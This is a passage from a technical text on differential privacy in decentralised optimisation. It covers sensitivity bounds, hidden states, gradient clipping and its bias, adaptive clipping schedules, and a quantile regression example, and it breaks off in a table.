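In each step the old difference shrinks and the changed record adds a fresh term of order 1/n. Starting from d_0 = 0, the bound after T steps is

d_T ≤ (2L/(λn)) · (1 − (1 − ηλ)^T).

It levels off at 2L/(λn), where the shrinkage exactly offsets the fresh term. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Private ERM for Smooth Objectives*, prove a limit of the same form, 5L(λ + β)/(nλβ), which is between 2.5 and 5 times larger.

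If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, the old difference need not shrink, and the bound grows linearly with the number of steps, as 2ηLT/n. Without convexity, a step can stretch the old difference by a factor of up to 1 + ηβ. The bound then grows exponentially until the limit on gradient length becomes the tighter constraint, because each run moves by at most ηL per step. The table gives the bounds for n = 1,000, L = 1, β = 1 and η = 0.5, with λ = 0.1 in the strongly convex case.

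| Steps | Strongly convex | Convex | Not convex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.0080 | 0.010 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.0199 | 0.100 | 85 |

Two real training runs of a neural network may stay much closer together than 85, but smoothness and a gradient limit are not enough to prove it.

The constants change when each step uses a single record. Wu and colleagues analyse passes through a shuffled dataset, where each pass uses the changed record exactly once. For a convex loss, the sensitivity after k passes is at most 2kηL, which is not divided by n. Using batches of b records divides this bound by b. For a strongly convex loss and suitably decreasing step sizes, their bound is again 2L/(λn), regardless of the number of passes.

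### When only the fresh step counts

A private run usually does not need the accumulated bound. If the machine adds noise to its new parameters, releases them, and starts the next step from those noisy parameters, then both runs begin that step from the same parameters, because composition holds the transcript fixed. This makes d_t zero and leaves only the fresh term, 2ηL/n.

In the example, the sensitivity is 0.001 in every round. A machine that calibrated its noise to the accumulated difference would eventually add 20 times as much as necessary. The shortcut also does not require convexity, because the old difference, which a non-convex loss might increase, is zero. This is why neural networks can be trained privately with a usable bound.

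Fan, Luo and Zhang (2026), in *Private Decentralized Optimization with Noise Reduction and Bias Correction*, apply the argument to a more complicated update. Each machine combines its previous noisy direction with two new quantities: a gradient at the current model, and the change in gradient between the previous model and the current one, both on the same random batch. The previous direction looks like internal memory, but anyone with the public starting model and all the messages can reconstruct it, so it is a function of the transcript. The sensitivity comes only from the new part, which Fan and colleagues call the "fresh query". Under the add/remove convention it is at most

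(γC_g + (1 − γ)C_Δ)/b,

where b is the expected batch size, γ is the weight on the new gradient, and C_g and C_Δ are the clipping limits for the gradient and the gradient change. The bound holds for every possible history.

### Hidden states

The shortcut fails if the next message depends on something that the machine computed from raw data and did not release with noise, most commonly a noise-free copy of the parameters. If a machine adds noise only to the copy it sends and keeps training on the clean one, the clean copy can still vary when the transcript is fixed, and the message can differ by the full d_t. In the strongly convex example, 100 rounds then need about 17 times as much noise per round for the same total guarantee. Training on the clean copy has the benefit that the noise never disturbs the machine's own training.

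Momentum, a running average of past gradients, is also a hidden state if the machine computes it from clean gradients. The intermediate results are hidden states too when a machine takes several local steps between messages. With local steps, the difference starts from zero after each message and accumulates only until the next one. Ten local steps in the example give a sensitivity of 0.0080 per message.

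A hidden state can also improve privacy, if the machine adds noise at every step and releases only the final result. Chourasia, Ye and Shokri (2021), in *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent*, studied this case for smooth, strongly convex losses. With noise of variance 2ησ² at each step, they bound the Rényi privacy loss of order α after K steps by

(αS²/(λσ²n²)) · (1 − e^(−ληK/2)),

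where S is the most that one record can change the sum of the gradients. Composition gives αηKS²/(4σ²n²), which grows with K. For λ = 0.1 and η = 0.5, the hidden-state bound becomes the smaller of the two after about 64 steps, and after 1,000 steps it is 12.5 times smaller. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)* (2022) tightens it further. Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, prove that the loss also levels off for non-convex losses if the parameters stay in a bounded region and the gradient satisfies a weaker continuity condition.

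These results are of limited use under local differential privacy, where the adversary reads every message and therefore sees every state that a machine sends out. The bounds could help at most with the noisy local steps between two messages.

### Influence that returns through the network

Changing a record on one machine alters the message it sends. Its neighbours average that message into their own parameters, and part of the change comes back in the next round. In the earlier example of three machines in a line, each end machine keeps a weight of 2/3 on its own number. After two averaging steps, the first machine retains 5/9 of a change to its number, including 1/9 of the original change that went to the middle machine and came back.

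When the transcript is fixed, the neighbours' messages are fixed too, so the returning influence adds nothing. It matters when the messages are not part of the released output, for example when the machines use encrypted channels and publish only a final model. The recursion then has to track the differences on every machine in the network. If every machine takes a gradient step on a smooth, λ-strongly convex loss before averaging, and the rows and columns of the mixing matrix sum to one, the differences on all machines still add up to at most 2L/(λn). Averaging spreads the influence across machines without increasing the total. But a single neighbour with a non-convex loss can magnify the influence, and a dishonest neighbour can send back any message.

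*Distributed DP-Helmet* (Kirschte, Meiser and colleagues, 2022) avoids the return path by communicating only once. Each participant trains a model alone and adds noise, and a secure protocol then averages the models. The sensitivity is 2L/(λn), the same as for a single machine.

A bound for the whole network also requires facts that no single machine has. A machine can check the curvature of its own loss, but it must rely on the other machines' constants without checking them. When the data are split by feature, it cannot compute even its own exact gradient, since every prediction uses columns stored elsewhere. In their quantile regression algorithm, Xiao and colleagues define Δ as a supremum, describe calculating its explicit form as "highly challenging", and recommend estimating it in practice.

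### Messages that solve an optimisation problem

In some algorithms the message is the solution of a smaller optimisation problem, and there is no formula for how it depends on a record. Imtiaz, Mohammadi and Sarwate (2019), in *Distributed Differentially Private Computation of Functions with Correlated Noise*, call the sensitivity of such an output "very difficult to compute". A common example is the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), in which each machine minimises

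(1/n) · Σ ℓ(w; x_i) + (ρ/2) · ‖w − v‖².

The vector v combines the neighbours' latest messages with correction terms, called multipliers, that push the machines towards agreement. The constant ρ sets how strongly the solution is pulled towards v.

Strong convexity again gives a bound. The gradient of this objective is zero at the exact solution for D, and switching to D′ changes the gradient there by at most 2L/n. *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation* (2024) uses the standard inequality that the distance from any point to the minimiser is at most the length of the gradient at that point divided by the strong-convexity constant. That constant is λ + ρ for the ADMM objective, so the two exact solutions are at most 2L/((λ + ρ)n) apart. The multipliers must also be a function of the transcript. If the machine updates them with its clean solution, they are a hidden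 state.

As Zhang and colleagues note, algorithms in practice return approximate solutions. If the solver stops as soon as the gradient is no longer than τ, each approximate solution lies within τ/(λ + ρ) of the exact one, and the bound becomes

(2L/n + 2τ)/(λ + ρ).

With L = 1 and n = 1,000, even a tolerance of τ = 0.001 doubles the sensitivity. A machine that uses the formula for exact solutions may therefore add only half the noise it needs. Kirschte and colleagues criticise earlier distributed work for covering only the exact optimum and ignoring what the training algorithm leaks. They instead use Wu and colleagues' bound for the algorithm that actually runs. The same approach works for an inner problem, where the machine can fix the number of gradient steps and apply the recursion.

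### Outputs that jump

Some functions have no useful sensitivity bound even when every record is small. Suppose a machine sends the direction in which its data vary most, represented by a projector, a matrix that projects any vector onto that direction. If the variance is slightly larger along the horizontal axis than along the vertical one, the machine sends the horizontal direction. Replacing one record can make the vertical variance larger, which changes the projector by √2 in Euclidean distance. In many applications, more records make such near-ties less likely, but they do not make this change smaller, so Δ does not fall with n.

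Cen and colleagues deal with this by testing for stability first. Each machine divides its records into blocks, so that one record can affect only one block. It computes a projector for each block and a score based on how many pairs of projectors are close together. It then adds noise to the score, because the test result could reveal something about the records, and compares the noisy score with a threshold. If the dataset passes, the machine combines the projectors in a way that limits the effect of outliers, and adds Gaussian noise. If the dataset fails, the machine sends a random subspace that does not depend on the data. The sensitivity bound applies only to datasets that are stable enough, and the noisy test makes it very unlikely that any other dataset passes. This method protects against arbitrary replacement of a record, but the machine sends a useless message when too few of the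 projectors are close together.

### Neural networks and hardness results

For a neural network, the unknown quantity is often the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input. If a machine sends a network's output for a record, this constant times the largest distance between two records bounds the sensitivity of that output. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers quickly gives an upper bound on the network's constant, but the bound is sometimes very loose. For example, a network with one hidden layer that computes max(0, x) − max(0, x) always outputs zero, so its Lipschitz constant is zero, but the layer-by-layer bound is 2.

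*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that finding a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero. NP-hard means that no algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the input size unless P = NP, which few researchers expect. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem remains hard for networks with few inputs. Under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption, the running time must grow roughly like the number of neurons raised to a power proportional to the number of inputs. With two or more hidden layers, even approximating the constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) shows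 that, under the same hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation even within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the network's size, when distance is measured by the sum of absolute differences or by the largest difference in any coordinate.

Convexity helps less with neural networks than it did with gradient descent. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, consider a network that adds up terms of the form max(0, a·x). Its Euclidean Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector you can get by adding up some of the weight vectors a. With r vectors there are 2^r possible sums, and deciding whether the longest reaches a given length is NP-complete. *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) reports that for convex ReLU networks the constant is easy to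 find if distance is the sum of absolute differences. Gaussian noise needs the Euclidean constant, and converting from the easier one can overstate it by a factor of up to the square root of the number of inputs.

A similar result holds for inner optimisation problems. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (Li, Liu and You, 2026) examines how fast the solution to a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints can change as a parameter changes. The solution is piecewise linear in the parameter, with one piece for each set of constraints that can hold with equality, and there may be exponentially many pieces. Finding the largest slope is NP-hard, even if the parameter is a single number, but takes polynomial time if the number of variables or constraints is fixed. Approximating the largest slope within about 3% is also NP-hard.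 Privacy doesn't require that precision, because overestimating Δ by 3% adds only 3% more noise.

Sensitivity is also hard to compute outside learning. In a database query that joins patients to their visits, one patient can add as many rows as they have visits. *Computing Local Sensitivities of Counting Queries with Joins* (2020) states that finding even the local sensitivity, which concerns only the actual database, is NP-hard in the size of the query, and gives fast algorithms for some common types of query. Arapinis, Figueira and Gaboardi (2016), in *Sensitivity of Counting Queries*, bound the sensitivity for databases that obey known constraints. *Individual Sensitivity Preprocessing for Data Privacy* (2018) proposes a general way to replace a function whose sensitivity is too large with one that respects chosen limits, but proves that computing the replacement is NP-hard.

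Checking the privacy of a finished program can be even harder. *The Complexity of Verifying Loop-Free Programs as Differentially Private* (2019) shows that even approximating the privacy level of a program without loops is NP-hard. *Deciding Differential Privacy for Programs with Finite Inputs and Outputs* (2019) proves that, for general programs, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a program is differentially private, even when the input and output are each a single yes or no.

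All of these are worst-case results, and most concern exact values or close approximations. Calibrating the noise only requires a valid upper bound that is not too loose. The results on Lipschitz constants also describe how a fixed network responds to its input, so they do not prove that the sensitivity of every training step is hard to bound. But they do make it unlikely that anyone will find a general program that takes an arbitrary update and quickly returns a tight Δ.

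### The fresh step for three kinds of message

For a well-chosen message, the sensitivity bound for one round is a short formula. *Differentially Private Optimization for Smooth Nonconvex ERM* (2023) gives 2B/n for the average of n gradients of length at most B, and this is multiplied by the step size η. *Output Perturbation for Differentially Private Convex Optimization* (2021) gives 2L/(λn) for the exact minimiser of an average loss. This bound is also the limit of the recursion. The table uses n = 1,000, C = L = 1, η = 0.5, λ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, and measures sensitivity to replacing one record.

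| Message | Sensitivity bound | Value | What the bound requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of vectors | 2C/n | 0.002 | Every vector has length at most C |
| One gradient step with clipping | 2ηC/n | 0.001 | The machine clips each gradient to length C and starts from released parameters |
| Exact minimiser of the machine's loss | 2L/(λn) | 0.02 | Gradient limit L, strong convexity, an exact solution |
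| Exact ADMM solution | 2L/((λ + ρ)n) | 0.0018 | The same, and v is a function of the transcript |

The division by n depends on the loss being an average. *Output Perturbation for Differentially Private Convex Optimization* also covers losses that give extra weight to the worst-fitting records. For these losses, the general bound is 2L/λ, which is 20 in the example, regardless of how many records the machine has.

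The exact minimiser has 20 times the sensitivity of a clipped gradient step, but the machine releases it only once. With the same σ, that release uses as much of the privacy budget as 400 gradient steps, because the squared sensitivities add up over rounds.

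## How does clipping put a chosen bound in place of an unknown one?

The sensitivity bound for a clipped gradient step does not require a curvature constant or an exact solution. The machine sets a clipping bound C before training and shortens every longer gradient to length C. This enforces a limit that would otherwise need proof, which makes clipping the standard choice for neural networks. However, the shortened gradients may no longer average to the true gradient.

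### The operation and its bound

Clipping multiplies a gradient g by a number no larger than one:

clip_C(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖₂).

A gradient longer than C keeps its direction and gets length C, and a shorter one stays as it is. In each round, the machine draws a batch of records, clips each record's gradient g_i separately, and computes

(1/b) · Σ clip_C(g_i),

where b is a public batch size, fixed in advance.

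If the transcript and the choice of records are fixed, every unchanged record has the same gradient in both datasets. Adding or removing a record then adds or removes one term of length at most C, which changes the result by at most C/b. Replacing a record removes one term and adds another, so it can change the result by up to 2C/b. With C = 1 and b = 100, these sensitivity bounds are 0.01 and 0.02.

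The argument makes no assumptions about the loss function or the size of the records. Biccari and Song (2026), in *When to spend privacy*, also take the maximum over all possible parameters, so the bound holds wherever the noise moves the model. They note that the exact sensitivity may be smaller than 2C/b, but that privacy requires only a valid upper bound.

Under the add/remove convention, dividing by a fixed b ensures that adding or removing one record moves the average by at most C/b. If the machine instead divides by the number of records actually in the batch, removing a record also changes the divisor, and the average can move by up to 2C/b.

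### Why the machine must clip each record

Averaging the batch first and clipping the result once takes less memory and computation than clipping every record separately. It still limits the message to length C, but one record can then determine the whole message. If a record has an enormous gradient, the average points in nearly the same direction as that gradient, and clipping leaves a vector of length C pointing that way. Replacing the record with an opposite one would reverse the vector, so the sensitivity is 2C, however large the batch.

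*DataGuard* (2026) gives the sensitivity as C for per-record clipping and 2C for per-batch clipping. The first figure applies to a sum of b clipped gradients, which can have length bC, and the second to a single vector of length at most C. For a batch of 100, the noise under per-batch clipping can therefore be 200 times larger relative to the longest possible message, even though the sensitivities differ only by a factor of two.

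A compromise is to split the batch into k small groups, clip each group's average, and average the results. One record affects only one group, so the sensitivity is 2C/k. *DP-Auditorium* (2023) reports that developers often leave out the 2. They then add half the required noise, so a stated ε of 1 is actually 2.15 at δ = 0.00001.

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) found a larger error in the published code of a method that clips inside the layers of a neural network. The code computed the gradient of the average loss over a batch of 4,096 images, which divided each image's contribution by 4,096 before clipping. It then divided the sensitivity by 4,096 again, so the noise was too small by that factor. The stated guarantee was ε = 0.21, but an attack on the trained models showed that ε was above 2.79.

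### The bias

Clipping distorts the average when large gradients tend to point in a different direction from small ones. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, and 800 stayed for 2 days and 200 for 12, so the mean stay is 4 days. The hospital estimates this mean by gradient descent on a single number w. For a patient who stayed x days, the loss is ½(w − x)² and the gradient is w − x. At the true mean, w = 4, the gradient is 2 for each short stay and −8 for each long one, and these average to zero over all 1,000 patients.

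With C = 1, clipping changes these gradients to 1 and −1, and their average is 0.6. Gradient descent therefore moves w down, away from the correct answer, until the clipped gradients cancel at w = 2.25. For any C up to 8, w settles at 2 + C/4. For larger C, nothing is clipped near the solution and w settles at 4.

The table also includes the effect of noise for 100 rounds, each using all 1,000 records, with step size 0.1 and a total of ε = 1 at δ = 0.00001 under replacement. These settings give a noise multiplier of 37.3 and a noise standard deviation of 0.0746C in each round.

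| Clipping bound C | w settles near | Error from clipping | Standard deviation of w from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 4 | 0 | 1.7 |

More rounds, or more patients in the same proportions, would not change the error from clipping. The best C here is close to 8, but the hospital can learn this only from its private records.

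*How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) describes when the bias is serious. It shows that the average clipped gradient is a positive multiple of the true gradient plus an error. The size of the error divided by that multiple is at most 16 · min(s, s²/C), where s² is the mean squared distance of the records' gradients from their average. If the records' gradients are similar, s is small and clipping mostly shortens the step. In the hospital example, s is 4 and clipping can reverse the step's direction.

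Once C is below the length of nearly every gradient, lowering it further shrinks the clipped average and the noise in the same proportion. A larger step size undoes the change, so very small values of C all behave similarly. Such small values often work well in practice. *ADP-VRSGP* (2025), which presents a decentralised method, cites good results with a threshold of 0.1, and with tight clipping for large image models.

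Some methods therefore stop tuning C and rescale every gradient to roughly the same length. *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (2026) lists several, including Auto-S, which rescales each gradient g to g/(‖g‖₂ + r), where r is a small constant, so that its length is always below 1. A later variant, DP-PSAC, gives less weight to gradients close to zero, which Auto-S can enlarge greatly. Rescaling removes the need to choose C, but the bias remains. In the hospital example, as C approaches zero, w settles at 2, which is the median stay.

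### Lowering the bound during training

Gradients usually get shorter as a model improves. Zhu and colleagues plot gradient lengths while four machines train ResNet-18, an image classifier. After a while, the lengths fall below the constant clipping bound C. From then on, clipping changes nothing, but each machine still adds enough noise to hide a gradient of length C.

The obvious remedy is to lower C over time. *PAC-DP* (2026) keeps C constant for the first 60% of the rounds, to avoid cutting the long early gradients too much, and then lowers it along a cosine curve to 10% of its starting value. It uses the same 60% and 10% for all its datasets and models.

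Such a schedule keeps the privacy guarantee as long as it does not depend on the private data, because replacing a record then changes neither C nor the noise level in any round. Biccari and Song prove this for any noise schedule fixed in advance. They also prove that a procedure that uses the private data to choose the schedule must itself be differentially private, and that its privacy loss adds to that of the training.

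### Dyn-D²P

The method of Zhu and colleagues, Dyn-D²P, lowers the clipping bound and raises the privacy budget per round. Each machine holds n records. In round k of K, counted from zero, it picks one record at random, computes the gradient, and clips it to

C_k = C₀ · ρ_c^(−k/K).

It then computes the round's budget μ_k and the standard deviation of the noise σ_k:

μ_k = μ₀ · ρ_μ^(k/K),

σ_k = C_k/μ_k = (C₀/μ₀) · (ρ_c · ρ_μ)^(−k/K).

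ρ_c and ρ_μ are constants greater than one. If both equal 2, over the run the clipping bound halves, the budget per round doubles, and the noise falls to a quarter of its initial level. A binary search finds the μ₀ for which all rounds together meet the total budget.

The machine adds the noise to the clipped gradient, takes a step, and sends the new parameters to its neighbours. Links may be one-way and may change between rounds, so the weights a machine uses to average its incoming messages may not sum to one. Each machine also sends a running scalar weight, and the recipients divide by their own combined weight to correct the average. These scalars depend only on the network, so they reveal nothing about the records.

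### The noise and bias terms

Zhu and colleagues bound the average squared length of the true gradient over the run, which should be close to zero once the model stops improving. In their bound, the schedules enter the noise error through the factor

T₁ = (average of C_k²/σ_k²) · (average of σ_k²).

Clipping contributes a second term, T₂. It is proportional to the product of the true gradient's length and the share of record gradients longer than C_k, averaged over the rounds. With suitable settings, everything except T₂ shrinks in proportion to 1/(√m · n · μ_total) for m machines on a given network, but T₂ need not shrink however many machines take part. Zhu and colleagues argue that C_k should fall as the gradients shrink, so that the share of clipped gradients stays roughly constant.

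The bound supports the falling C_k better than the growing μ_k. For given clipping bounds, T₁ is smallest when σ_k² is proportional to C_k (by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so μ_k should fall in proportion to √C_k. If C is constant, doubling μ_k over the run makes T₁ about 17% larger than keeping μ_k constant.

A growing budget can still help, partly because the bound weights every round equally while users only care about the final model. Later steps can partly correct early noise, but not the noise in the last round. Biccari and Song therefore minimise the expected squared distance between the final parameters and those of a noise-free run. In a simple case with linear updates, they find that the budget μ_k² should be proportional to the square root of the round's effect on that error. If each step shrinks earlier noise by a constant factor, this rule gives exponentially growing budgets,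 as in Dyn-D²P.

### The experiment on 20 machines

Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, split evenly across 20 machines. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs, for a privacy guarantee at δ = 0.0001 on each machine. Without privacy, accuracy was 82.16%.

| Method | ε = 0.3 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bound and budget | 46.37 | 60.02 | 71.11 |
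| Growing budget only | 64.12 | 69.37 | 76.30 |
| Falling clipping bound only | 66.93 | 72.02 | 77.65 |
| Both (Dyn-D²P) | 71.87 | 75.06 | 79.89 |

At ε = 0.3, the growing budget alone recovers about 50% of the accuracy lost to privacy, the falling clipping bound alone recovers 57%, and the two together recover 71%. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, a smaller network's accuracy improved from 45.37% to 84.88% at the same ε, compared with 89.98% without privacy.

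Tuning probably accounts for some of the gain. Zhu and colleagues tried five constant clipping bounds, from 1 to 5, for the baseline, but 64 combinations of ρ_c and ρ_μ for Dyn-D²P, and reported the best result for each. With the steepest schedule, C_k falls from 7 to about 0.7, lower than any constant bound they tried. The search also used the training results, and the stated ε doesn't include the privacy loss from the search. That omission is harmless on a public benchmark, but a hospital that copied the procedure would have to tune on public data or count the search against its privacy budget.

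### Which neighbours does the noise formula cover?

Zhu and colleagues define neighbouring datasets as "differing on a single entry" and keep n fixed in their formulas, which most naturally implies replacement. Each round uses one record, so b = 1 and the sensitivity under replacement is 2C_k. The formula σ_k = C_k/μ_k uses C_k, which is correct only for adding or removing a record. Under replacement, every true μ_k is therefore twice the stated one. When the μ_k are small, a stated ε of 1 at δ = 0.0001 is actually about 2.2. When they are large, the gap between the stated and true ε is much greater, because the method's rule for the total contains e^(μ_k²).

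The rule is an approximation for many rounds that each reveal little, but μ_k can be large. In the experiment, each machine has 2,500 images. For a total of ε = 1 over 4,000 rounds, for example, the rule allows a constant μ_k of about 2.2, so the noise has less than half the standard deviation it would need for μ_k = 1. An observer can exploit the low noise by watching for a single round in which the message moves unusually far in the direction of the suspected record's gradient. Even under add/remove, this simple test succeeds often enough to rule out any ε below about 2.7.

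Neither problem is inherent in the schedules, because a machine can use 2C_k in the noise formula and check the total with a numerical accountant. But until someone recomputes the ε values in the table, they are hard to compare with those of other methods.

### Adaptive clipping by a private quantile

A schedule fixed in advance may not match how gradient lengths change. In *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019) instead adjust C to follow a chosen quantile of the lengths, such as the median. They developed the method for training with a central server, where C limits each participant's whole update, but a machine can also apply the method to the gradients of its own records.

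In each round, the machine counts the records in its batch whose gradients are no longer than C. It adds Gaussian noise to the count and divides by the batch size to get a noisy fraction p. For a target quantile γ, it then sets

C ← C · exp(−0.2 · (p − γ)).

If the target is the median and p = 0.8, too few gradients exceed C, so C falls by about 6%. If C starts so low that every gradient exceeds it, C grows tenfold in about 25 rounds. Andrew and colleagues recommend starting low, because a C that is far too high adds a great deal of noise in the first rounds.

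The count needs little noise to protect it because it is one number with a small sensitivity. For a batch of 100, adding noise with standard deviation 5 keeps p within 0.1 of the true fraction about 95% of the time. At a noise multiplier of 1, the noise on the gradients must rise by only 0.5% to keep the total guarantee unchanged. Clipping at the median did as well as the best fixed C on five of the six tasks tested.

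The new C depends on the records only through noisy counts. If the privacy accounting treats those counts as released, C is a function of the transcript, so the noise scale is allowed to depend on C. *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* (2026) also uses a median, but each participant computes it directly from the gradient lengths of its own records. Replacing one record can then change the clipping threshold and the noise scale as well as the message, which the proof for a fixed C does not cover.

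Later methods extend the idea. *Exploring the Limits of Differentially Private Deep Learning with Group-wise Clipping* (2022) estimates a separate quantile for each layer of a network, using 1% to 10% of the privacy budget. *DP-MacAdam* (2026) describes AdaClip, which subtracts a running estimate of the mean gradient and divides each coordinate by its typical scale before clipping. Coordinates that vary little then get less noise. Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues (2026), in *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, adjust C with a statistic computed from the model's weights alone. If those weights are already computed from the noisy messages, the adjustment uses no additional privacy budget.

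Clipping still introduces bias when the bound C follows a quantile. *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* (2024) analyses clipping at an exact quantile, and *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a fixed quantile leaves an error that never vanishes. Without privacy noise, a suitable schedule for the quantile and step size avoids this error. With privacy, raising the quantile also raises C, which requires more noise.

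### Clipping gradients and their differences

Another way to reduce the sensitivity is to send less new information in each round. The update of Fan and colleagues, called PRDO, does this by correcting the previous noisy direction, v_{t−1}, instead of computing a new one from scratch:

v_t = (1 − γ) · v_{t−1} + γ · g_t + (1 − γ) · d_t + noise.

Here γ is a weight between 0 and 1, and g_t is the batch average of the records' gradients, each clipped to length C_g. The term d_t is the average change in the records' gradients since the previous model, with each record's change clipped to length C_Δ. As shown earlier, the sensitivity is at most (γC_g + (1 − γ)C_Δ)/b under add/remove. Under replacement it is at most twice that. If the model moves little between rounds and the loss is smooth, the changes are short, so C_Δ can be small without distorting them.

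In their experiment, Fan and colleagues set C_g = 1, C_Δ = 0.001, γ = 0.05 and b = 100. The sensitivity is then about 0.00051, about a twentieth of the 0.01 for sending the clipped gradient alone. The noise falls by less, because v_t also contains noise from earlier rounds. Its standard deviation levels off at about a sixth of that of the noise in a single clipped gradient. Ordinary momentum with the same weights, v_t = 0.95 · v_{t−1} + 0.05 · g_t, reduces the noise by almost exactly as much, so any advantage over momentum must come from the correction d_t.

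Ten machines in a ring, each with a different mix of CIFAR-10's ten classes, trained an image classifier for 9,500 rounds. PRDO uses a technique called Exact Diffusion to correct the bias that these differences cause. The table gives test accuracy in percent at δ = 0.00001.

| Method | ε = 4 | ε = 6 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRDO | 53.37 | 54.28 | 54.42 |
| Exact Diffusion | 52.96 | 54.08 | 54.19 |
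| Exact Diffusion with momentum | 53.07 | 53.95 | 54.22 |
| Decentralised gradient descent | 47.83 | 48.69 | 49.00 |

Most of the improvement over plain decentralised gradient descent comes from Exact Diffusion, which adds about five points. PRDO beats the best alternative by 0.2 to 0.3 points, or 20 to 30 of the 10,000 test images. Each figure is an average over five late checkpoints, and Fan and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between runs.

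The chosen settings leave little room for a larger gain, because over the whole run the clipped differences can contribute at most 0.019 to the length of v_t, while the clipped gradients can contribute up to 1. With C_Δ this small, clipping may also cut off much of the correction. The convergence proof assumes that clipping never shortens a gradient or a difference, so its error bound leaves out clipping bias. The sensitivity bound holds without this assumption, even if every difference is longer than C_Δ.

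## Can a machine estimate the sensitivity from its current gradient?

Some methods scale the noise to the length of the current gradient, to avoid adding noise for a clipping bound that the gradients no longer reach. The noise shrinks as the model improves, so accuracy hardly suffers. But sensitivity measures how far a record could move the message, and a short gradient does not limit that.

Xiao and colleagues recommend an estimate of this kind for quantile regression on feature-split data. Their algorithm is a good test case because its messages are simple enough that we can calculate exactly how one record changes them.

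### One entry per person

Quantile regression predicts a chosen quantile τ of an outcome, such as the median (τ = 0.5), whereas ordinary regression predicts the mean. If u is the outcome minus the prediction, the loss is τu for positive u and (1 − τ)|u| for negative u. With τ = 0.25, the loss is 0.25 for an outcome one unit above the prediction and 0.75 for an outcome one unit below, which pushes the predictions down to the lower quartile.

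This loss has a kink at u = 0, where its slope jumps. Xiao and colleagues smooth the kink by averaging the loss over a small window around each u. The bandwidth h sets the window's width. The smoothed loss is still convex, and they reject an older smoothed version because it isn't.

Each of the m machines holds a table X with one row x_i per person and a few columns. A person's full prediction is the sum of all the machines' contributions. In its place, each machine uses m·z_i, where z is its copy of the vector of running estimates described earlier, called the auxiliary vector. The machine's gradient is

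g = (1/n) · Σ a_i x_i, with a_i = K̄((m·z_i − y_i)/h) − τ.

Here y_i is the outcome, and K̄ is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. The weight a_i is close to 1 − τ when the prediction is far too high and close to −τ when it is far too low.

In each round, the machine updates its coefficients β and its auxiliary vector:

β ← β − ηg,

z ← z − ηXg.

It then sends z to its neighbours and averages their vectors with its own, once or several times. The second update keeps the sum of the auxiliary vectors equal to the sum of the machines' contributions Xβ, so repeated averaging brings each z_i close to 1/m of the full prediction.

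### The privacy theorem and the estimate

In the private version, the machine adds Gaussian noise to g and uses the noisy gradient in both updates. The theorem defines Δ as the largest Euclidean change in the outgoing vector z when one record in the machine's table changes. The noise has the covariance matrix

(2 ln(1.25/δ) · Δ²/ε²) · (XᵀX)⁻¹.

The first factor is the square of the classical rule's σ. The matrix (XᵀX)⁻¹ appears because the machine multiplies the noise by X before sending it. The theorem guarantees (ε, δ)-local differential privacy within each round for any ε up to 1.

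Xiao and colleagues argue that Δ falls exponentially as the auxiliary vectors approach agreement, so the estimate they recommend changes from round to round:

- In the first round, it is 2R‖β⁽⁰⁾‖, where β⁽⁰⁾ is the machine's starting coefficient vector.
- In every later round, it is 2R‖g‖.

R is the length of the longest feature vector in the machine's own table. The estimate takes little extra computation because the machine already computes the gradient for its update.

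### What one record changes

After the first round, the machine's current z is a function of the transcript. The outcomes are outside the privacy guarantee, so they stay fixed too. Replacing the features x_i with x_i′ therefore leaves every weight a_i unchanged, and the new gradient is exactly

g′ = g + (a_i/n) · (x_i′ − x_i).

The message changes in two ways. The person's own entry changes by

−η · [(x_i′ − x_i)·g + (a_i/n) · x_i′·(x_i′ − x_i)],

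and the entry of every other person k changes by

−η · (a_i/n) · x_k·(x_i′ − x_i).

If both versions of the record have length at most R, the first term in the square brackets is at most 2R‖g‖, which is the recommended estimate. The estimate therefore covers most of the change in the person's own entry, but it leaves out the effect of the changed gradient on everyone else's entries.

Each of those other changes is of order 1/n, but there are n − 1 of them, so their combined Euclidean length is of order 1/√n. This length does not depend on ‖g‖. When the model fits well, the terms a_i x_i cancel in the average and the gradient approaches zero, but the individual weights do not. In median regression, a person whose outcome is far from the prediction still has a weight of about ½ or −½.

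In this example, a machine with 20,000 records and R = 3 fits a median, with features scaled so that XᵀX/n is the identity matrix. We replace a record of length 3 and weight ½ with its opposite, in the direction where the person's own entry changes most. The table leaves out the common factor η.

| Length of the gradient | Estimate | Combined change in other entries | True change ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
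| 1 | 6 | 0.021 | 1.0 |
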